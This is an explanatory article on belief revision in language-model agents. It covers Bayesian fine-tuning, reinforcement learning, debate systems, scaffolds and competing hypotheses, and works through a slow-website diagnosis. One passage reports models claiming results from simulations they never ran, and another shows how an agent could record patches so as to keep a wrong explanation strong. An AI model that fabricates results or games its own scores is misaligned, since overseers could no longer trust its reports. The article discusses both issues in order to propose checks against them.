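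Ordinary fine-tuning also depends on what researchers choose as the correct response. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer over five rounds. One copy of Gemma-2 9B had learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, which is sometimes wrong, and another had learned the user's true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The first copy had an advantage on this measure because it had trained to imitate that assistant, but its internal activity also contained a more accurate estimate of what the evidence implied about the user. In early rounds, the true choice may depend on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so it is a poor guide to what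 a model should believe.

Rewarding outcomes can teach a model to abandon a failing rule, but only under certain conditions. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on games in which a key normally opens a chest but fails by chance 20% of the time. For some rules, there is also a 5% chance that the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After k failures, the probability of a changed lock is

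π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The ideal probability for the hammer is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so a player should try the key twice before switching. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the ideal. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%, so the models favoured the key more strongly after one failure and the hammer more strongly after two.

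When the models tried the hammer in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures in the training games, they didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs, and became even less likely to try it. The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the models can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability p, the chance that a group of N contains such an attempt is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The models had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of these groups in a run was about 35. With groups of 16, that takes about 240 groups if 1 attempt in 100 switches and wins, but about 2,200 if only 1 in 1,000 does. With four to eight times as much training, the models learned the rare switch in 15 of 20 runs. However, the game always offers the hammer next to the key, so the models learned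 when to switch without having to think of an alternative.

### Propagating: changing beliefs by small edits

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a debate system that propagates revisions automatically. Each agent stores its position as a network in which assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a thesis. Each item has a strength from 0 to 1, and no supported claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. When an agent weakens an assumption, a program lowers the strength of the claims that depend on it and recalculates the thesis. Under this rule, an assistant that had lowered overload to 0.12 could not keep recommending new servers at 0.9.

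Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, CHAL can weaken a belief that still has independent support. If the assistant had listed overload as a support for the claim that a backup runs at night, that claim would fall to 0.12, even if an engineer had also seen the backup on the schedule.

Agents can change their positions only by adding or altering one item at a time, which Giovannelli and Kent present as a practical version of AGM's minimal change. An agent can still replace a wrong explanation by retracting its claims one by one and then rewriting the thesis. But each agent tries to maximize the strength of its thesis, which by default is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), and this can discourage replacement.

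Suppose overload rests on three claims, each with a strength of 0.8, so its overall strength is 0.8 × 3/4, or 0.6. The assistant responds to the three anomalies by adding a patch for each, as a new claim with a strength of 0.6. The average falls to 0.7, but overall strength is still 0.7 × 6/7, or 0.6, so the anomalies have not weakened overload. If the patches were any stronger, overload would become stronger than before, although Bayes' theorem lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.12. Retracting one of the original claims instead would lower overload's strength to 0.53, and retracting two would lower it to 0.4. An assistant that made only edits that raised overall strength would therefore never reach the login fault.

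If the assistant instead enters each patch as an assumption behind one of the original claims, with a realistic strength of 0.2, the three claims fall to 0.2 and the thesis to 0.15. Whether CHAL protects a wrong explanation therefore depends on how honestly an agent records its patches. The debate puts some pressure on a wrong explanation, because an agent that loses an exchange has to weaken something, and another agent can still hold a rival explanation.

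The published tests cannot show how well debate works, because the agents, which were based on o4-mini, debated questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. An empiricist agent did better when the judge scored only logic, and a supernaturalist agent did better when the judge scored only ethics. Debates about faults with known causes would show whether agents can escape a wrong explanation.

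### Does the remedy belong in the scaffold or the model?

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that scaffolds alone cannot repair the failures they found in research agents, and that reasoning itself has to become a target of training. Part of their evidence is that the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variance in performance. But they compared just two generic scaffolds, one in which the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text and one in which it calls tools in a fixed format. Neither keeps a list of hypotheses or calculates their predictions. The two scaffolds differed too little for the choice between them to explain much of the variance, so this figure is weak evidence about a scaffold like EvoSCM.

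In the EvoSCM tests, adding the scaffold improved explanations more than upgrading the model did. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the ordinary agent raised its explanation score from 39.8 to 51.6, while adding EvoSCM to GPT-5.4 raised it to 65.3. The two models are closely related, however, so a more different model might have changed the score more. The four other scaffolding methods that Zhao and colleagues tried on GPT-5.5 all scored below the ordinary agent.

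A scaffold also helps only if the model can use it. When Takahara and Mizoguchi ran their protocol with GPT-4.1, in one of the three runs the model proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

Filbry and colleagues take a third position, suggesting that scaffolds which tightly control each update may no longer be necessary because reasoning models can already apply Bayes' theorem exactly when they have all the hypotheses and probabilities. Their evidence for this covers the arithmetic of updating. They still want agents to keep an explicit record of their beliefs. This is because when the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only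 10% of cases.

Takahara and Mizoguchi found that models without access to code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. A protocol that relies on an agent to certify its own evidence might not catch this, so they suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

The evidence that training helps comes mostly from small, closed worlds, and none of these studies trained a model on open-ended research like the tasks of Ríos-García and colleagues. Training may also help with realistic data. Igoe and colleagues report that Qwen3 overreacted to biological evidence when it answered without reasoning, while Ibis0, a version trained with reinforcement learning, responded more selectively.

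Scaffolding and training may work best together. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a kind of revision that a model almost never attempts, but a scaffold that prompts the model for a rival explanation after every anomaly could make it attempt such revisions more often. The model might then learn to revise without the scaffold. These studies did not test that combination.

### Keeping several explanations in play

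In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that a scientist with a single explanation grows attached to it, as a parent does to a child, and begins to look for facts that fit. He proposed that scientists instead develop every reasonable explanation from the start. This also makes it easier to recognize when several causes are acting together.

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, turned a similar idea into a procedure called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence in a table, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. In the website example, three anomalies count against overload and none against the login fault. But the tally leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was initially. An analyst who accepts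 a patch to a hypothesis can also change an entry from "inconsistent" to "consistent" without accounting for how improbable the patch is.

Controlled trials have had mixed results. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues tested the procedure on 24 people in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) and found that it reduced bias only in those with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had learned the procedure with analysts who had not, using a task with calculable probabilities. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in a related 2019 article that the trained analysts skipped some steps, so part of the problem may be how people apply the procedure.

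A statistical correction helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

EvoSCM benefited more clearly from keeping rival models, scoring 63.3 with one model and 74.9 with four. One likely reason is that its models are precise enough for their predictions to be calculated, while an analyst filling in a table has to rely on judgment. The 2018 trial also gave analysts the hypotheses, so it did not test whether the procedure helps people think of new ones, which was a large part of Chamberlin's aim.

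### A routine for the slow website

The website assistant can combine the most useful parts of these remedies. It first logs all three anomalies together, each with the prediction that failed, and carries its probabilities forward from one anomaly to the next.

The assistant then estimates how probable each patch was before the anomaly appeared. For example, it might look at old schedules to see how often a backup runs. It also checks whether a single patch, such as faulty logs, would explain several anomalies.

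Next the assistant names a rival explanation, the login fault, and compares it with overload and all its patches. If the logs are sound, this comparison raises the probability of the login fault to 0.88. But both causes lie within the company's own systems, so the assistant also asks what outside them could produce this pattern, and thinks of the recommendation server. Giving that cause a probability of 0.3 leaves the login fault with 0.62 and overload with 0.08.

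Finally, the system chooses a test that separates the explanations. For each test, it first records how likely a fast page is under each explanation. Then, for each of the two results, fast or slow, it multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of that result under that explanation and keeps the largest product. The sum of the two products it keeps is the chance that its best diagnosis after the test will be correct.

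| Test | Fast page if overload | Fast page if login fault | Fast page if recommendation server | Chance of a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | | | 0.62 |
| Add more servers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Switch off recommendations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

Engineers would learn almost nothing about the two leading explanations from adding servers, the fix implied by the original diagnosis. They could test both explanations by switching off the recommendations for a few minutes at 4 a.m., which costs about $50. If the pages stay slow, the probability that the login fault is the cause rises to 0.85, and engineers should inspect that service next. If the pages load quickly, the probability that the recommendation server is the cause rises to 0.79. The assistant should then put the order for new hardware on hold and ask the supplier what its server does at the start of the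 hour.
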